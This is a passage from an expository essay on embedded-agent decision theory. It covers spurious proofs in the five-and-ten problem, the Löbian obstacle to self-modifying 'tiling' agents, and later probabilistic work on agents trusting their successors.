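These criticisms are fair, but it is hard to see how they explain why the car takes the slow road. The car's program does not change during the search, and the car describes it correctly. Flint told a reader that even a perfect self-model would not have prevented the error, because the problem was how the car used the model. A car that kept strictly to the agent model would have done better. It would have treated the road network as a function from routes to arrival times, put in FAST and got 1pm. Flint's car also treats its own choice as a fact to derive from its program, and the spurious proof requires that step.

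The more promising part of Flint's diagnosis is his advice to look at the car from outside. He writes that we don't need to put ourselves in the car's place and wonder why it reached its conclusion, because we can see that it does not behave as we want and choose another design. The April essay likewise criticizes designers who ask what they would do in a machine's place when they could pick the design with the best results.

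Demski and Garrabrant had already answered this in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They agree that the right choice is easy to see from outside, because anyone comparing designs has already divided the world into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes, "which is most of the work". From the inside, the agent has no such hole to look at, so it can't observe how the world depends on its choice.

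The diagnoses differ mainly on whether the agent can be separated from its world, and the answer depends on who has to separate them. Often the designer can do it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the split between a language model and the software that turns its text into actions as a design choice. The split makes a system more modular and easier to govern, but it also introduces bottlenecks and sensitivity. Where engineers have built a boundary like this, Flint's advice is good, and so is the proposal to substitute a modified agent. The advice is much less help to an agent that has to find the boundary itself. Slepnev told a reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that the agent does not necessarily receive the world's code already separated into itself and everything else, and has to find its own copies in that code.

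Perhaps designers invent counterfactuals, and there are no correct ones for an agent to discover. Demski and Garrabrant take this possibility seriously but think the puzzle remains, because people make such decisions all the time from inside the world they are reasoning about. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 can still ask what would happen if she took the $5. Her answer may be absurd, for example that she would have to be blind, but it does no harm because she still takes the $10. When the proof-based agent knows that it will take the $5, its absurd prediction about the $10 can keep it from switching. It seems hard for a person to get stuck like this, and Demski and Garrabrant say that we do not yet understand why.

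## The Löbian obstacle: why an agent cannot certify its own reasoning

Flint's car acts only on proofs it has already found. An agent that builds another agent, or that puts off a decision, has to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet. In a 2013 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem makes relying on such proofs very hard to justify, a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle.

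They had in mind AI systems that rewrite themselves many times. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the system's goals, 100 rewrites would have about a 63% chance of corrupting them at least once. Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the paper, that some rewrites may therefore require something like mathematical proof. A proof from true axioms adds no new risk of failure at each step.

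### Approving a successor

In the model, an agent has a goal G and a theory T. It takes an action *a* only if it has found a proof in T of "if the agent takes *a*, then G". One of its possible actions is to build a successor that uses the same rule and theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use the term "tiling agents" for agents that would approve successors like themselves, because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

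Suppose the goal is to keep a reservoir from overflowing, and the successor will control the gates. The parent can't work out in advance what the successor will do, because that depends on calculations only the successor will have time for. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treat this as a requirement, the Vingean principle: the parent must approve the successor from general facts about its design, without predicting its particular actions. So the parent reasons about an arbitrary action *a* of the successor:

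1. If the successor takes *a*, then T proves "*a* → G". (the successor's rule)
2. If T proves "*a* → G", then *a* → G. (needed)
3. If the successor takes *a*, then G. (from 1 and 2)

Line 2 has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves it for a particular action only if T also proves *a* → G for that action. If the parent proved each implication itself, for every gate and setting, the successor's own checking would add nothing. To approve the successor without doing that checking itself, the parent needs □φ → φ for every φ, and a theory that proves all of these proves every statement.

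The parent can't even rule out obvious blunders this way. Suppose T proves that shutting all the gates in a storm makes the reservoir overflow. If T is sound, the successor will never shut them all, because it will never find a proof that doing so achieves the goal. But to establish this from the successor's rule, the parent would have to prove that T contains no such proof, which would amount to proving T consistent, and that is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

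An agent that never builds anything has the same trouble with its own future self. If it waits an hour for a better weather forecast, it is relying on whatever it will prove in an hour's time. It can approve this if it can simulate its later reasoning and check each proof, but it can't, in general, approve reasoning it doesn't foresee. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that sophisticated agents would need to approve reasoning they can't foresee, and that they should seek information because they expect it to improve their decisions, not because of a built-in rule that information is good. In a 2015 MIRI report on the wider problem, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself.

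### Losing strength with each generation

An agent can trust a theory weaker than the one it uses. Let T₁ be T with added axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. If T is sound, so are the others. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, but the sequence of successors ends after a few generations.

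Starting higher in the list does not help. An agent that used all the theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on together could approve a successor that used any one of them. But the successor has to use a particular one, say the millionth, and from there the countdown is finite. Logicians can extend the list beyond all the finite numbers, but every descending sequence still ends after finitely many steps.

The later agents can also prove fewer theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and the player always wins eventually. For each particular height, PA can prove that the player beats hydras of that height, but it cannot prove that the player beats hydras of every height. A theory with suitable axioms about the truth of PA's proofs can prove this general result. If a parent with the stronger theory builds a successor that uses only PA, the successor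 will be unable to prove it.

### Why this is a different problem from the car's

The car can prove "□P implies P" for a single sentence P because finding a proof of P sends it down the slow road, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable, and the proof misleads the car. A parent agent building a successor needs the same implication for statements that its proofs do not make true, such as whether the reservoir will overflow if gate three opens. Löb's theorem prevents the parent from proving the implication for such statements in general.

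Fallenstein's 2013 note shows that an agent can face the Löbian obstacle without having the five-and-ten problem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has to prove only that the action it takes achieves its goal. Suppose the goal is to get at least $7. The agent can prove that taking the $10 achieves this. To take the $5, it would need a proof that if it takes the $5, it gets at least $7. Acting on that proof would make the proven statement false, because the agent would take the $5 and get less than $7. A sound theory contains no such proof, so this agent, which Fallenstein calls a satisficer, avoids the five-and-ten problem. It still faces the Löbian obstacle when it considers building a successor.

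The satisficer avoids the problem because it does not consider what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. But somebody has to choose its threshold. With a goal of at least $4, the agent could correctly take the $5 instead of the $10.

The five-and-ten problem can also affect agents that don't look for the best possible action, which real agents can rarely find, let alone prove to be the best. Fallenstein's example is the meliorizer, an agent that has a fallback action and departs from it only if it proves that another action pays more. Suppose the fallback is taking the $10. The meliorizer might find a spurious proof of "if I take the $10, I get $1", compare that with the $5 it can prove it gets from the other bill, and take the $5. Fallenstein notes that Slepnev's example of a program that supplies a spurious proof is easy to adapt to this agent.

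So a cautious default does not protect an agent from spurious proofs. This seems important for an agent considering rewriting itself, since its natural default is to leave its program unchanged. A spurious proof that leaving it unchanged would turn out badly could lead the agent to make a change that leaves it worse off.

### Workarounds inside logic

Having each theory trust the next one up avoids the descent, but it leads to inconsistency. Suppose T₀ has axioms stating that whatever T₁ proves is true, T₁ has the same axioms about T₂, and so on forever. (These theories are different from the ones in the countdown above.) No theory directly trusts itself, and the successors never run out. But T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ therefore trusts its own proofs, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

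Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair this by having theory number *n* trust the next one only if *n* is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets. An agent can check this for any particular *n* by a finite computation, so each generation can approve the next. But T₀ cannot prove that the condition holds for every *n*, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent, and this blocks the step from T₀ to T₁ in general.

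The repair works, and every theory in the sequence is at least as strong as the original T, but there is a bizarre side effect. T₀ can prove that if the condition held for every *n*, T₀ would be inconsistent in the way just described. It therefore derives that the condition fails for some *n*, which means that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that uses T₀ has to accept this, though hardly any mathematician believes it.

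Their other construction adds a symbol *k* for a number whose value the theory does not determine. The new axioms say that if *k* is above zero and the theory proves a statement about *k*, then the statement holds with *k* − 1 in place of *k*. If a successor proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for *k* − 1 steps. From outside the theory, we can see that the axioms are consistent with *k* being as large as we like, so the line of successors can be as long as we like. It is less clear what an agent would mean by *k*, or why the agent should believe axioms about it.

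These constructions show that a proof-based agent can approve successors without loss of strength, though we would not want an agent to believe either theory. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, reports later work on agents that can approve similar successors in environments about which they can prove some basic favourable facts. It shows that causal graphs with a particular structure are one such environment, and simplifies the conditions for building a tiling meliorizer.

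One reader of Yudkowsky's post doubted that this work would matter in practice, because there were so many possible models of future AI that work on any one of them was very unlikely to prove relevant. Yudkowsky replied that research has to start with some precise model, if only to make its failings clear. He compared the paper to a description of perfect chess with unlimited computing power, which is far from a working chess program, but someone who couldn't give it would be confused about chess. The reader has been right about this model so far, since today's leading AI systems don't choose their actions by searching for proofs. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require them to, and according to the paper, the corresponding problem for probabilistic agents remains open.

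### Confidence from outside the theory

According to a 2021 proposal, there is no obstacle to remove. Any agent that acts on its proofs already assumes that they are true of the world. This assumption lies outside the theory, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it. The agent should accept another agent's proof in the same theory for the same reason that it accepts its own. People often reason this way without first proving that their reasoning is sound.

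A critic asked what the agent would then do differently. If the agent adopts its confidence as an axiom, "whatever T proves is true", the result is a stronger theory, T₁. An agent that uses T₁ can trust agents that use T, but it can't trust itself or other agents that use T₁. If the axiom also covers proofs that rely on it, the theory becomes inconsistent. If the confidence stays outside the agent's reasoning, the agent still has no proof that building the successor achieves its goal, so it still doesn't build it.

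The proposer answered that both agents could hold the extra assumption as long as they accepted proofs only in T. The parent would then not have to share the successor's other assumptions. The proposer also argued that a definition of trust must be a bad one if it implies that an agent fails to trust itself. The critic thought this answer ran into the same obstacle, because each agent still relies on more than it can endorse in others.

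The critic seems to be right about Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents, which need a proof before they build anything. But the exchange suggests a different design, in which engineers could require every agent in the line to act only on proofs in T and to build only agents with these same two restrictions. Anyone who trusts T can then see, one generation at a time, that no descendant will take an action that fails to achieve the goal. The drawbacks are that no descendant may ever adopt a better theory, and that each follows the rule about building without being able to prove that it is a good rule.

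### Agents that use probabilities

People usually expect their future selves to be right often enough, and do not demand a proof that they will be right. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but this alone did not show that any probabilistic agent would approve its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sets out to show this for agents that maximise expected utility.

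They also redefine approval as trust. One agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The trusted agent may be the same agent at another time, a different machine, or a person. An AI system that trusts people in this sense does not want to interfere with their decisions, including a decision to modify the system.

Their simplest theorem concerns a version of UDT in which the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Every plan that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. For example, instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot can pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have. If the agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues do not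 find this very satisfying, because an agent that decides everything in one calculation makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

An earlier version of UDT chooses its response to each situation separately, so it has other choices of its own to trust, but it can fail to coordinate them. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of the first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, its best choice is red, and it may end up with only $5. It would therefore have good reason to rewrite itself to always press green.

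The main theorem assumes there are no such coordination failures and compares a self-modification with the best ordinary action. Rewriting itself now to force a certain response later is worth the same to the agent as pretending to rewrite itself and later giving that response anyway. Neither can be worth more than the best combination of a present and a later response. The agent expects its later choice to do as well as the later response in that combination, so it has nothing to gain by forcing the choice and does not strictly prefer any self-modification. As the Vingean principle requires, the agent knows how it will choose later but need not know which response it will choose.

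This is an advance on the 2013 constructions because the agent does not have to believe anything strange about set theory. But the assumptions are strong. Each modification must change the response to only one situation and must not force further modifications. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Their proof also needs an agent that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and they do not supply a realistic one.

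They hope to build one from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent has not had time to prove or disprove. The early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for an updateless agent because it is supposed to act as it would have wanted to from the start. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few extra conditions on the probabilities would lead to a more realistic theorem, but they have not proved one. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says that the programme has many unpublished results and is still far from yielding any non-obvious advice.

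An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption about later choices. If the agent may underestimate the value of its later choice by some amount, a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most that amount. When the agent makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, the average error shrinks to zero as it learns. One version of this result needs assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related. Another drops these assumptions but requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions, more and more rarely, so this version doesn't help an agent that decides only once.

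The proofs also assume that earlier and later decisions use the same learned probabilities. They leave open the case of a successor that learns its own, which is much closer to the case Yudkowsky and Herreshoff began with. An average that shrinks to zero also does not limit the damage from any one modification, and Yudkowsky wanted something like proof because a single bad rewrite could be catastrophic.
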